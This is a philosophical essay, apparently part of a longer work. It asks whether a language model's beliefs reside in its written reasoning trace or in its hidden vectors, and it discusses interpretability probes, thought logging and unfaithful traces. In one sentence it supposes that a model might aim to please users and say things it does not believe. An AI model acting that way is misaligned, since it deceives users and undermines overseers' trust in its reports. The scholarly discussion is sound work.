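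Even Fodor accepted something like this for arithmetic. In a review of Carruthers that Clark quotes, he wrote that he would not be surprised if some arithmetical thinking applied memorized procedures to public number symbols, such as "now carry the '2'". Fodor thought the concession mattered little, but it matters more for Carmen's problem, because nearly everything the model writes is a numeral or an arithmetical sign.

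Clark suggests that external text might also be part of a hybrid vehicle, so his view gives the most support to someone who wants to locate beliefs in a trace. But he requires the other parts of the vehicle too. According to Carruthers, Clark held in his earlier work that a neural episode already carries each individual thought, and that the sentence is a tool for memory and longer reasoning. If the same were true of a model, "10 × 3 = 30" would be an aid to thinking, and the belief would be in the hidden states.

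Clark also reports a small simulation by Clowes and Morse that resembles the choice between feeding back tokens and feeding back vectors. They evolved simple neural networks to move shapes up, down, left or right on command. Every network fed its output layer back in as input, and some also had a loop that fed back the command words. Without the word loop, the networks seemed unable to learn all four tasks. The networks that could switch the loop on and off did best. In these tiny networks, then, feeding back words added something that feeding back activations did not. But the words repeated a command the network had already received, and the loop may have helped just by keeping that command available.

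*Language and Thought* (Rothschild, 2024) gives a more general reason why words might help. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 192 bits to store, while a low-quality 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million. The video also shows details such as the thief's coat and the color of the bicycle. Rothschild argues that leaving out such details makes general inference computationally tractable, because a system predicting the next word has far fewer possibilities to consider than one predicting the next frame. He thinks this explains why the AI systems that reason well across many subjects are the ones trained on language. In a lightly edited version from May 2026, he adds that reasoning models support his conclusions.

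Advocates of latent reasoning commonly object that a written token passes on at most about 16 bits. If Rothschild is right, having so few options may be part of what makes the next step manageable.

However, Rothschild compares systems trained on language with systems that are not. Coconut was trained on language, including written solutions, so it could have learned the useful abstractions in training and then applied them without writing out its reasoning. His argument therefore supports the claim that language matters in training more strongly than the claim that it matters in the trace. The argument also doesn't extend to belief, because he counts a system as reasoning if it produces good inferences and sets aside whether it has mental states.

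### From inner sentences to written steps

None of these writers says that a model's trace holds its beliefs. Someone who wants to say so can combine Fodor's belief box with Clark's suggestion that text may be part of a thought's vehicle.

The resulting view has much in its favor. Carruthers uses "thought" for a discrete state that is true or false, has effects, and shares parts with other thoughts. A written step seems to fit this description. The model either wrote 30 or did not, whereas the hidden state in the Coconut run gave only a ranking of candidates. The numeral keeps its meaning in a later equation, and the model can reread the step hundreds of tokens later. Someone could also stop the model halfway and give the question and the unfinished trace to a second copy to finish. The copy would receive none of the first model's hidden states, so its only information about the first model's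 progress would come from the text.

On this view, a sentence in a trace gets into the belief box only if the model goes on to use it as true, so the role of belief belongs to the text and the network together. Traces also contain guesses, suppositions and mistakes that the model later corrects. If a model writes "Suppose she solved 8 crosswords" and then "No, that was the sudokus", it would be a mistake to credit it with both beliefs.

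Another objection is that written sentences leave out too much. *Thought, language, and the argument from explicitness* argues that natural language cannot be a vehicle of thought because it is not explicit, as a vehicle of thought must be. "10 × 3 = 30" is a fair example of this lack of explicitness, since the minutes and the crosswords have to come from the question. The vehicle of the full belief would then be the equation, the question, and whatever in the network connects them, which is closer to Clark's hybrid than to a single sentence of Mentalese.

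### Covering up a premise

Stich's thought experiment makes the view testable. He imagines a small screen inside a person's head that displays English sentences. If the screen showed only the text of Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, nobody would think it displayed the person's beliefs. Even if the sentences matched the beliefs perfectly, they might be a by-product, and they would be only a by-product if surgeons could remove the screen without changing anything the person thought or did.

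Now suppose a device scans the screen, finds "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian", and adds "Sven loves pasta". To check that the device draws its conclusion from these sentences, Stich suggests covering up "Sven is an Italian". If the conclusion no longer appears, that sentence was part of the inference.

A trace is close to a real version of this screen. Suppose a model reads some notes about the guests at a dinner and writes the same two premises. A researcher can stop it there, delete "Sven is an Italian", and let it continue. The model has to process the edited text from scratch, because otherwise its attention could still draw on hidden states computed from the deleted sentence. If the model no longer concludes that Sven loves pasta, the premise passes Stich's test.

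Other edits would show whether the inference depends on form. If the researcher changes the second premise to "Sven loves pasta", the model should not conclude that Sven is Italian, although the words are nearly the same. If the premises are about lempuses and grimpuses instead of Italians and pasta, the model should still draw the matching conclusion. Studies that Millière and Buckner review suggest that models partly meet this standard. Like people, they do better on logic problems when the valid conclusion is also believable. In one study, a model had a general mechanism for syllogisms, but the model's knowledge of the world could override that mechanism.

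Deleting a premise can give a misleading result, though. If the conclusion still appears, the sentence may have had no effect, or the model may have worked out Sven's nationality again from the notes. In Carmen's problem, the model can recompute a deleted "10 × 3 = 30" because the 10 and the 3 are still in the question. A better test is to change the equation to "10 × 3 = 20" and see whether the total becomes 60. A model that still answers 70 has not relied on the written subtotal alone.

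Not every trace would pass this test. Millière and Buckner point out that when a person works on a scratchpad, each written step is a key part of the input to the next, but this is not necessarily true of reasoning models. Some studies have found that the validity of a trace has surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is correct, and that training on nonsensical traces can even improve performance. The sentential view should therefore be limited to particular steps in particular traces, because it is too strong to say that a model believes whatever it writes.

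Passing the test also doesn't show whether the sentence or the hidden states computed from it carried the belief. When a researcher deletes the sentence and reruns the model, both disappear, so the result shows only that the model's output depended on at least one of them.

### When there is no text

The Coconut model answers 70 without writing an equation that a researcher could hide. Someone who holds the sentential view can respond in three ways, each with a drawback.

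The simplest option is to deny that the model has any active belief during the hidden steps. It has its trained weights and it produces an answer, but in between there is only computation. This view is at least consistent, and it has a precedent in ordinary models. They do a lot of computation before each token, and few people would describe that computation in terms of belief.

This view rules out explanations by belief in cases where they would be useful. Suppose the written run and the hidden run both go wrong and answer 60. In the written run, the explanation might be that the model believed the subtotal was 20. If a state in the hidden run led to the same mistake in the same way, a defender of the view still could not give that explanation, because nothing was written down. Fodor's theory does not support this restriction. He attributed beliefs to infants, who neither speak nor write,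 because he held that they think in Mentalese. A follower of Fodor who denies belief to the Coconut model needs evidence that its vectors lack the structure of sentences, and the absence of English does not show this.

A more moderate response is that the model forms beliefs again when it resumes writing text. For example, after the first stage of Coconut training, the model still writes "5 × 8 = 40" and "30 + 40 = 70". On this view, it comes to believe that the subtotal is 30 when it writes the second equation. This is somewhat plausible because a written token, unlike a ranking of candidates, commits the model, so later steps have to work with the 30 or correct it.

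But on this response, the model did not infer the belief from any other belief, so it is more like a hunch than the result of a calculation, even if the hidden steps did the multiplication correctly. Also, if the model samples its tokens, the same hidden state might produce "30" on one run and "20" on another. The model would then have different beliefs in the two cases, though nothing about it differed until the random choice. A defender can accept that, but it makes the belief depend on the sampling procedure as much as on the model's reasoning.

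A defender who wants to say that the model still has beliefs in the hidden run can say that the vectors contain sentences in another code. This response fits best with Fodor's view, which never required mental sentences to look like written ones. Stich compares them to the words on a cassette tape, which nobody can detect without the right equipment.

The difficulty, as Stich points out, is that it is easy to find a function that maps inner sentences to whatever meanings we like. He imagines a man called Otto whose inner screen shows "It's raining" whenever it snows. Otto expresses the belief by saying "Es schneit", German for "It's snowing". Clearly he believes that it is snowing, so the code for his screen must differ from ordinary English. But if we can choose a new code for each head, we can choose one on which the same shapes mean "sleet" or anything else. In the same way, the second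 hidden state in the Coconut run could encode "the subtotal is 30" or an unrelated sentence from Gibbon.

To rule this out, the defender has to say what makes one code the right one. Stich discusses a proposal from Wilfrid Sellars and William Lycan that an inner state counts as a token of a sentence if it plays roughly the same role in inference as that sentence does for us. This would exclude the Gibbon reading, since a line about the Roman Empire doesn't combine with 40 to give 70. But a vector could play the right role without having any parts that correspond to words, and then it would carry the belief without being a sentence. So a sentential account also needs a code in which the same component stands for 30 across problems and the arrangement of the components affects what the model does next. Whether hidden vectors have this structure is an empirical question. If they don't, the defender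 has to return to denying that the model has beliefs during the hidden steps.

If a Coconut model has sentences in its vectors, an ordinary model that writes "10 × 3 = 30" may well have them too, before it writes anything. In that case, Fodor would be right that belief requires sentences, but the sentences that carry the belief would be in the model's vectors rather than in the trace.

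## The view that hidden vectors can carry propositions

When Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded the second hidden vector in the Coconut run, the top-ranked token was 30. To carry the belief that the subtotal is 30, the vector would have to represent a whole proposition, not just a number. Someone who accepts Fodor's theory can argue that it might, because vectors can have sentence structure that is hard to see. Someone who rejects it can argue that a state doesn't need this structure to be true or false, as long as it has the right connections to the world and to what the model does next. Philosophers developed both arguments for minds and older neural networks, so applying them to continuous thoughts is a reconstruction.

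### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 dilemma assumes that systematicity is a psychological law, so that anyone who can think that John loves Mary must also be able to think that Mary loves John. They argued that only structured mental symbols could explain such a law. If so, a neural network that computes with these symbols merely implements a language of thought, and a network without them leaves the law unexplained.

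Their argument allows that a network could be systematic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone could build a network that can represent both John loving Mary and Mary loving John, but could just as well build one that can represent only the first. Nothing about networks in general guarantees systematicity, whereas a system of mental sentences does.

Some researchers accept Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument and study networks as implementations of symbol systems. Others, including Dennett, think human thought is less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. Horgan and Tienson look to the environment to explain systematicity. Survival depends on keeping track of objects whose properties keep changing, so creatures that could represent only some combinations of objects and properties would do badly. A similar explanation might account for why trained language models are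 as systematic as they are. Names turn up in every position in their training text, so a model that could handle "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John" would often predict the next word badly. This explanation wouldn't make their systematicity a law.

Paul Smolensky's reply is the most relevant to hidden vectors. He denied that a network with structured representations must merely implement a classical symbol system, and he described a way for vectors to have structure.

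### Storing word order in a vector

Suppose a network represents two made-up words by the vectors dax = (1, 2) and wug = (3, 1). The simplest way for it to represent "every dax is a wug" is to add them, which gives (4, 3). But "every wug is a dax" also gives (4, 3), although it means something different. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. The network has to represent which word is in which position as well as which words are present.

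In Smolensky's tensor product representations, each position has a vector too. The position is a role and the word in it is a filler. The network multiplies every number in the filler by every number in its role, which gives a small matrix, and then adds up the matrices. With subject = (1, 0) and predicate = (0, 1), "every dax is a wug" works out as follows:

dax as subject: rows (1, 0) and (2, 0)

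wug as predicate: rows (0, 3) and (0, 1)

sum: rows (1, 3) and (2, 1)

| Sentence | Adding the words | Tensor product |
|---|---|---|
| Every dax is a wug | (4, 3) | rows (1, 3) and (2, 1) |
| Every wug is a dax | (4, 3) | rows (3, 1) and (1, 2) |

The matrices differ, so the network can tell the sentences apart. (The example leaves out "every" and "is", which would need roles of their own in a fuller version.)

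To find the subject of the first sentence, the network multiplies the matrix by the subject role. The top row gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), which is dax. Multiplying by the predicate role gives (3, 1), which is wug. This step is called unbinding. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that it recovers the fillers perfectly if the role vectors are at right angles to each other. If they overlap, multiplying by a role returns a mixture of the fillers. But *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) points out that the network can unbind by multiplying by other vectors instead, as long as the roles are linearly independent, meaning that no role is a weighted sum of the others.

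With such simple roles, the two words are the columns of the matrix. If the roles are (1, 1) and (1, −1) instead, "every dax is a wug" becomes a matrix with rows (4, −2) and (3, 1). Neither column is dax or wug, so a person looking at the matrix would not see either word, but both can be recovered exactly. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1) gives (2, 4), which is twice dax, and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (6, 2), which is twice wug.

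### Is it a language of thought?

Fodor and McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990 with a stricter definition of a part, on which one expression is a classical constituent of another only if it is present whenever the larger one is. English sentences meet this condition, since nobody can write "John ran and Mary jumped" without writing "John ran". The matrix with rows (4, −2) and (3, 1) does not, because (1, 2) doesn't occur in it. They granted that such a matrix has constituents "in an extended sense" but denied that these could explain systematic inference, since the mechanical operations in Fodor's explanation of inference would have no literal parts to respond to.

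Niklasson and van Gelder, among others, answered that a network can respond to the structure without literal parts, and the example supports them. Changing the sign of the second column gives rows (4, 2) and (3, −1), which represent "every wug is a dax" under these roles. This swaps subject and predicate without extracting either word, and it would work for any other pair of words. If the sentences began with "no" instead of "every", the swap would be a valid inference, from "no dax is a wug" to "no wug is a dax". So Fodor and McLaughlin's objection looks too strong, although a real network would still have to learn such operations.

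Aydede questions whether Smolensky's proposal is a rival to Fodor's. He thinks a mental sentence could take a physical form without literal parts, so a network whose operations are sensitive to the structure in its vectors may be using Mentalese. Whether Smolensky refuted Fodor's view or showed another way it could be true matters little to the question of what carries a belief, because either way a vector could play the role of a sentence.

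The language of thought still has defenders. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) updated Fodor's argument from scientific practice, which is that there is good reason to think language-like representations exist because the best theories in cognitive science posit them. In a published response, *Neither neural networks nor the language-of-thought alone make a complete game*, Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2023) agreed that such representations exist but denied that they make a complete theory on their own.

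Piccinini argues in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* that neuroscience rules out Fodor's version of the language of thought for brains, because neurons do not compute digitally. He thinks the evidence supports a "nonclassical" version, in which some neural representations mirror some of the structure of language without being strings of digital symbols. His evidence is about nervous systems and so doesn't apply to language models, but his criteria for a language-like representation are more useful here. At a minimum, it needs constituents that work as subjects and predicates and combine into simple sentences, which must in turn combine into complex ones.

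The dax matrix has a subject and a predicate. To build "if every dax is a wug, then every wug is a fep", a network would have to use whole matrices as fillers in a larger structure, and exact tensor products grow with each level of nesting. A hidden state has a fixed size, so beyond some depth a model would have to approximate them.

### Structure in language models' vectors

Smolensky proposed tensor products as a way to design networks. Nobody designs language models in this way, but they might learn something similar. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this with a formula that turns fillers and roles into a vector:

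vector = W(Σ filler ⊗ role) + b

The symbol ⊗ is the multiplication used for dax and wug, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. The researchers trained the formula to match the vectors that a model computes for many inputs. They then replaced the model's vectors with the formula's and checked whether the model's behavior changed. This kind of structure closely approximated the vectors in seven language models, including GPT-2-XL and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, and in most cases the model behaved much as before.

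They could also edit the structure by moving a word from one role to another. After a model had read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the role of subject adjective to that of object adjective, and the model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In another test, they trained the formula on sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the formula still gave good vectors for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. This is evidence against the model having a separate, unrelated vector for every pairing of a word with a position.

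This is strong evidence that vectors can have sentence-like structure. But the vectors in these examples encode sentences the model has been given, whereas a continuous thought has to carry an intermediate result that does not appear in the question. The Coconut model started as a smaller relative of GPT-2-XL, so it may have had similar structure at first, but its later training did not require it to keep that structure.

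A vector could also have the filler-and-role structure that Smolensky described without being a sentence in Fodor's sense. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) applies the same mathematics to a model that plays the board game Othello. The 64 squares are the roles, and the three fillers are an empty square, the current player's disc and the opponent's disc. A board position is more like a map than a sentence, since it specifies what is on every square and has no "if" or "or".

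A model can also represent a relation without storing all of it in one vector. When a model reads "Greg lives in Italy", it computes hidden states for "Greg" and "Italy" at different positions. Feng and Steinhardt found that these two hidden states share values in a small part of the vector, which Chalmers describes as a binding subspace. If the text then says that Carol lives in Peru, the hidden states for "Carol" and "Peru" share a different set of values. Feng and colleagues used these shared values to build what they call a propositional probe. It finds the names and countries, matches them by their shared values, and outputs propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

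Models seem to use such links in several ways. When asked who lives in Italy, a model can find Greg from his position in the list, from his link to Italy, or from a pointer to Greg himself. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) calls these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. Across nine models and ten tasks, the positional mechanism worked well for entities near the beginning or end of a text but was unreliable in the middle, where the other two gave sharper signals.

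*Attention as Binding* (2025) suggests that attention is a loose form of unbinding. At each position, attention compares a "query" vector with the "key" vectors of earlier positions and gives more weight to the "value" vectors whose keys match. On this reading, the keys are roles and the values are fillers. This is more an interpretation than a discovery, and it fits best when the keys are nearly at right angles to one another and attention picks out only a few positions.

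These findings affect where to look for a belief about Carmen's crosswords. The second continuous thought might encode 30 and be linked to the hidden state for "crosswords" in the question, which later positions can still attend to. The proposition would then be spread over at least two vectors, so a search for all of it in the second thought would fail.

A list of tokens might miss a proposition even if one vector contains all of it. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) studied where a model's hidden states record who did what in sentences about one person doing something to another, such as a doctor treating someone. In three models with 12 to 27 billion weights, a simple probe identified the person acting almost perfectly from the full hidden state. When the probe used only the part that a technique called the J-lens can translate into words, it did worse than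 when it used a random part of similar size. The words decoded from a hidden state may therefore show which things the model is representing but not how they are related. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used a simpler way to turn vectors into tokens, so this result may not apply exactly to their list. Still, the absence of "crosswords" from that list is weak evidence that the vector has nothing to do with crosswords.

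### Propositions without sentences

Even if continuous thoughts have no stable fillers and roles, they might still carry propositions, as maps can. Most researchers accept that rats navigate with some kind of internal map, and some philosophers extend this to people. David Armstrong, and later Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, proposed that beliefs in general are relations to mental maps.

The usual objection is that maps cannot express logical relations. John might believe that if Plácido Domingo does not sing, either Gustavo Dudamel will conduct or the concert will be cancelled, and it is hard to see how a map could represent this belief. A pluralist can reply that people use sentence-like representations for such thoughts and maps for others. Fodor himself allowed for image-like representations alongside Mentalese. But the pluralist gives up the claim that beliefs in general do not require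 sentence-like representations.

Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) offers a more general answer, in which propositions themselves have no internal structure. He treats the content of a belief as the set of possibilities in which the belief is true. The content of John's belief is the set of possible evenings on which Domingo sings, Dudamel conducts or the concert is off. "Not" gives the possibilities outside a set, and "or" combines two sets. The contents stand in logical relations whether or not the vehicles have parts for "not" and "or". A vehicle only has to distinguish the possibilities it allows from those it excludes, and there is no obvious reason why a vector couldn't do that.

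The approach has a well-known difficulty with mathematics, which Carmen's problem illustrates. "10 × 3 = 30" is true in every possibility, and so is "5 × 8 = 40", so the two have the same content. Making the belief about minutes doesn't help, because Carmen spends 30 minutes on crosswords in every possibility in which she solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each. A model that has taken in the question has already excluded every other possibility, so working out the subtotal would add nothing to what it believes.

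Stalnaker responded that someone who learns a mathematical truth learns that certain sentences or other representations express a truth. This is awkward for anyone who wants to use his account to do without sentences. A defender could say instead that reasoning turns information the model already has into a form it can use. That is a fair description of what the hidden steps might do for Carmen's subtotal, but it makes the form of the vehicle matter again. The alternative is to accept contents more fine-grained than sets of possibilities. Chalmers leaves both options open, and mentions spatial structures as another kind of content a map might have.

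### What gives a vector its content

If the vector's structure doesn't determine what it represents, something else must. According to Chalmers, most theories of mental content appeal to information or use, and increasingly to both. On an information theory, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those of evolution or training. A network unit that responds to pictures of cats would represent cats. On a use theory, a state represents whatever it leads the system to act on or reason about. If amplifying the unit makes the model talk about cats, that also suggests the unit represents cats.

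Chalmers's example of a method based on use is a study by Meng and colleagues. They found the part of a language model that mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". When they edited that part to produce "Rome", the model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. Although this advice fits a changed belief, the edit seems to have changed something narrower. The edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", as would be expected of a person who believed that the tower was in Rome.

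Information alone does little to settle what the second continuous thought represents. The vector may correlate with the time spent on crosswords, but in problems worded like Carmen's, it will then correlate equally well with the product of the first and third numbers in the question. Chalmers says that information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition, and a subtotal is more like addition than like something perceived, such as a cat. The way later steps use the vector should narrow the possibilities. If the model adds it to the time spent on sudokus to get a total time, it is reasonable to read the vector as a time.

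Coconut's training also favors interpreting a vector by how it is used, because it rewards a thought only for helping to predict later text. If the vector represents a subtotal, it does so because a subtotal was useful for later steps.

Use theories have a weakness too, because they often fail to single out one interpretation. A model might use the vector in the same way whether it represents *Carmen spent 30 minutes on crosswords* or *30 is the first amount to be added*. If the system only ever does word problems, there may be no basis for choosing between them.

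### Thought logging

Chalmers wants interpretability research to aim at a system that lists all of a model's important propositional attitudes as it works. He calls this thought logging. His example is a log for a chess program, with entries such as "Goal: I win this game of chess" and a judgment, held with 80 percent confidence, that a certain queen move will win. A log for the hidden run on Carmen's problem might include:

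Judge (credence 0.9): Carmen spent 30 minutes on crosswords.

Judge (credence 0.9): Carmen spent 40 minutes on sudokus.

The credences are invented, and nobody has a system that could produce such a log. Chalmers would also like a log to record reasons, by linking an attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it. In this example, the log would link both judgments to the later judgment that the total is 70. A written trace provides something like this without any tools, if it is faithful.

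The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes and desires. Lewis proposed to state each belief with a sentence, either of our language or of Karl's. Chalmers adds that there may be propositions that neither language can express, and a log would need new notation for these. This matters for latent reasoning because Hao and colleagues hoped that continuous thoughts would represent reasoning steps better than language does. If they did, an English log would be a translation, and perhaps a poor one. A vector could have propositional content even if it had no good English translation.

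Existing tools each do part of the job. A probe can test whether a vector encodes a particular proposition, but researchers have to choose the proposition in advance and usually have to know when it is true. Sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that redescribe a hidden state as a short list of active features, don't require researchers to choose in advance. One study used an autoencoder with 34 million features, only about 100 of which were active at a time. But most of the features that people can interpret are concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than propositions. Feng and colleagues' propositional probe handles whole propositions, but only in small, regimented domains. Chalmers expects the project to take decades.

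### Four conditions for a belief

Even with a perfect list of propositions, we would not know which ones the model believed. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

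Herrmann and Levinstein have in mind a model that reads a sentence and internally marks it as true or false. A continuous thought is harder to test because there is no sentence to mark. A probe would have to identify which proposition the vector represents as well as whether the model takes it to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that researchers look at how a model represents possibilities, instead of always starting from sentences. The requirements below therefore adapt their conditions rather than restate them.

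Accuracy requires that the beliefs a probe finds are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success. For continuous thoughts, the probe should usually find the correct subtotal on problems that the model solves. But a probe can easily be accurate for the wrong reasons. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that could tell true statements from false ones with high accuracy. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in the original statements. Similarly, a probe that learned to find the product of the first and third numbers would do very well on problems worded like Carmen's. To rule this out, researchers would have to change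 the order of the numbers and include some that the solution doesn't need.

The second condition, coherence, is that the beliefs should be roughly consistent, should not depend on wording, and should extend to logical combinations. If a model believes that Paris is in France and that Proust was French, the same method should find that it believes both together. In Carmen's problem, the probe should find the same subtotal if the question gives the times in fractions of an hour. If the vectors represent 30 minutes for crosswords and 40 for sudokus, they should also represent the sudokus as taking longer. Coherence can't identify beliefs by itself either. Most Westerners' beliefs are also fairly coherent, so a coherent set of representations might track those beliefs instead of the truth.

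Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. A method that reads minutes from continuous thoughts should also read prices and distances, and ideally it should work at both the second thought and the fifth. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity in ordinary models, where even positive and negative statements about cities seemed to have different truth directions. Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity largely because it makes a representation useful to researchers. They allow that a model could track the truth piecemeal and still have beliefs in some sense. So a lack of uniformity seems to be weaker evidence against a continuous thought carrying a belief than a failure of the other conditions.

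The last condition, use, requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief. Suppose a model must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple to keep off the rain. If researchers edit its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it counts as false, the model should choose the newspaper. In the hidden run, changing the subtotal from 30 to 20 should change the answer from 70 to 60. An edit that simply made "60" more likely could also produce that answer, so the change should have the right effect on other questions too. Asked how much longer Carmen spent on sudokus than on crosswords, the model should now answer 20 minutes instead of 10.

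### Decodable information is not yet belief

The four conditions help answer the most common objection to reading beliefs from vectors, which is that it is too easy. A hidden state contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a probe may find a correlation in them that the model never uses. Researchers can test whether the model uses what a probe finds by changing the hidden state. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained probes to read the board from the hidden states of a model that plays Othello, then changed those states to represent a white disc in place of a black one. The model then made moves that suited the altered board. This is much better evidence that the model represents the board than the probes' accuracy alone.

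A subtler problem is that the probe may do the reasoning itself. Suppose a continuous thought contains 10 and 3 but the model has not yet multiplied them. A sufficiently flexible probe could learn to multiply them and output a subtotal that the model never computed. Simple probes reduce this risk. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, so it can't perform multiplication in general. But simple probes can miss information stored in a more complicated form. For this reason, Dawlah and colleagues also planned to test their readable subspace with probes that can multiply, so that a negative result would not just reflect a weak probe.

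Interventions can mislead as well. In two of the three models, Dawlah and colleagues could shift the model's answer about who had done something by pushing its hidden state in a certain direction. But this did no more than comparable control pushes to change which person the model's internal representation linked to that role. An intervention on a continuous thought could likewise change the model's output about the subtotal without changing its calculation.

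Some critics think no test of this kind could reveal a belief, because a language model only predicts text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with the way it achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and tracking the truth helped them achieve it. Similarly, keeping a correct subtotal may help a Coconut model predict text. Other critics think belief requires a conscious mind. Chalmers avoids this dispute by using a broader notion of propositional attitudes, on which even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees. That makes it much easier for a vector to qualify, but a critic can fairly say that Chalmers has changed the subject from belief to something less demanding.

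Even if the model does use the information, a harder question is whether it calculates with 30 because it takes the subtotal to be 30 or because it is trying out 30 as one candidate among several. Supposing something can have many of the same immediate effects as believing it, but the difference should appear when the number leads to a problem. If the model only supposed that the subtotal was 30, it should be able to drop the number and continue from another without any new information about Carmen. Chalmers notes that existing probes are not designed to tell such attitudes apart. A written trace sometimes marks the difference with a single word, such as "suppose", and a continuous thought would need some equivalent that later steps respond to.

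## The views that belief needs no inner vehicle, or that no belief remains

Defenders of the sentential view and of the vector view disagree about what carries a model's belief that the subtotal is 30, but both assume that something does. Interpretationists and dispositionalists reject that assumption. They think a belief is a pattern in what a system does and would do, so nobody needs to find a part that carries it. Eliminativists accept the assumption but argue that certain neural networks contain nothing that could carry a belief. They conclude that if minds are such networks, there are no beliefs.

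### Belief as a pattern in behavior

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behavior people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He later called this way of predicting behavior the intentional stance. For example, someone playing chess against a computer can ignore its circuits and ask what a player who wanted to win would do. As Stich explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), an object of any kind can qualify, as long as treating it as rational helps us predict what it will do.

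In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett compared beliefs to centers of gravity. A hoop's center of gravity is in the empty space in the middle, so taking the hoop apart won't reveal it, yet it helps predict when the hoop will tip over. Dennett reports that some philosophers attacked the comparison because they think centers of gravity are obviously useful fictions, and others because they think they are obviously real. He takes a position in between, that the patterns in behavior are real but there need not be a separate inner part for each belief.

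Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositional account puts less weight on prediction. On his view, someone believes that P if they have enough of the dispositions that people ordinarily associate with believing P. These include dispositions to act, to draw conclusions and to have certain feelings, such as surprise on learning that P is false. If someone has only some of these dispositions, there may be no definite answer to whether they believe that P. A language model that has no feelings could have at most some of them.

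### Two models that behave alike

Suppose one model solves Carmen's problem by writing equations and another solves it in hidden vectors. Both answer 70, and both answer 30 when asked how long the crosswords took and 10 when asked how much longer the sudokus took. On either account, the two models have the same beliefs about Carmen, or come equally close to having them, so reasoning in hidden vectors instead of written equations removes no belief. This is a reconstruction, since the accounts were about believers in general, not latent reasoning.

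Strictly speaking, the models behave differently, because a written trace is also output and only one model wrote "10 × 3 = 30". An interpretationist can reasonably discount this difference, just as we would credit the same belief to a person who does sums aloud and one who does them silently.

Timing is more of a problem, because a model that would answer 30 if asked has that disposition as soon as it has read the question, before it has multiplied anything. The hidden steps then seem to add nothing to its beliefs, as on Stalnaker's account. An interpretationist could reply that a model believes only what it can use without much more computation. The model would then already believe the subtotal if it could give it with no further continuous thoughts, but not if it needed two more. This reply seems workable, but it relies on facts about the model's processing that the original view was supposed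 to do without.

### Do language models show the right pattern?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (circulated in 2024 and published in *Philosophy of AI* in 2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask what interpretationism would require of a language model. On this view, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. A system therefore has both beliefs and desires or neither. A model could have internal representations of the world and still lack beliefs because its behavior was too disorganized to promote any goals.

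One worry is that a model only produces text, which hardly looks like action. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that we would not deny beliefs to a human who could act only through text. They also cite a study by Mei and colleagues of the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer suggests how to split some money and a responder accepts or refuses. After playing the responder, one version of ChatGPT made more generous offers as the proposer. Coding agents, language models that write software with access to files and other tools, are better evidence. They break a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails. A natural explanation of this behavior appeals to the agent's beliefs about the code and its goals.

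A user's prompt sets an agent's goals, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat is instability, because a small change in wording can make a model behave very differently. One response is to treat each session as a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another is writing. They also suggest that a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it does not believe. They leave the question open but expect representationalists to answer it more easily, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals.

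Cappelen and Dever are more confident. As Millière and Buckner describe their argument, we are justified in taking language models to answer questions because we reliably recognize question-answering in everyday life. Answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions, so we are justified in ascribing those too. The argument would apply to a latent model that answers 70, but it doesn't establish which beliefs the model has, and answering 70 does not obviously presuppose a belief about the crosswords.

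The usual objection to the intentional stance is that it counts too many things as believers. *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, notes that Dennett sometimes extends it even to a thermostat. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that talk of beliefs is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A thermostat fails this test because it only switches the heating on and off at certain temperatures, which we can describe without mentioning beliefs.

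This restriction counts against attributing beliefs to the small Coconut model. If it can only solve arithmetic word problems, "it multiplies and adds the right numbers" may explain its behavior as well as any belief about Carmen. A larger latent model that could also plan Carmen's next weekend, correct a friend's account of the last one and point out that she had missed lunch would be a much better candidate for belief. So an interpretationist would care less about the loss of the written trace than about how many different things the model could do.

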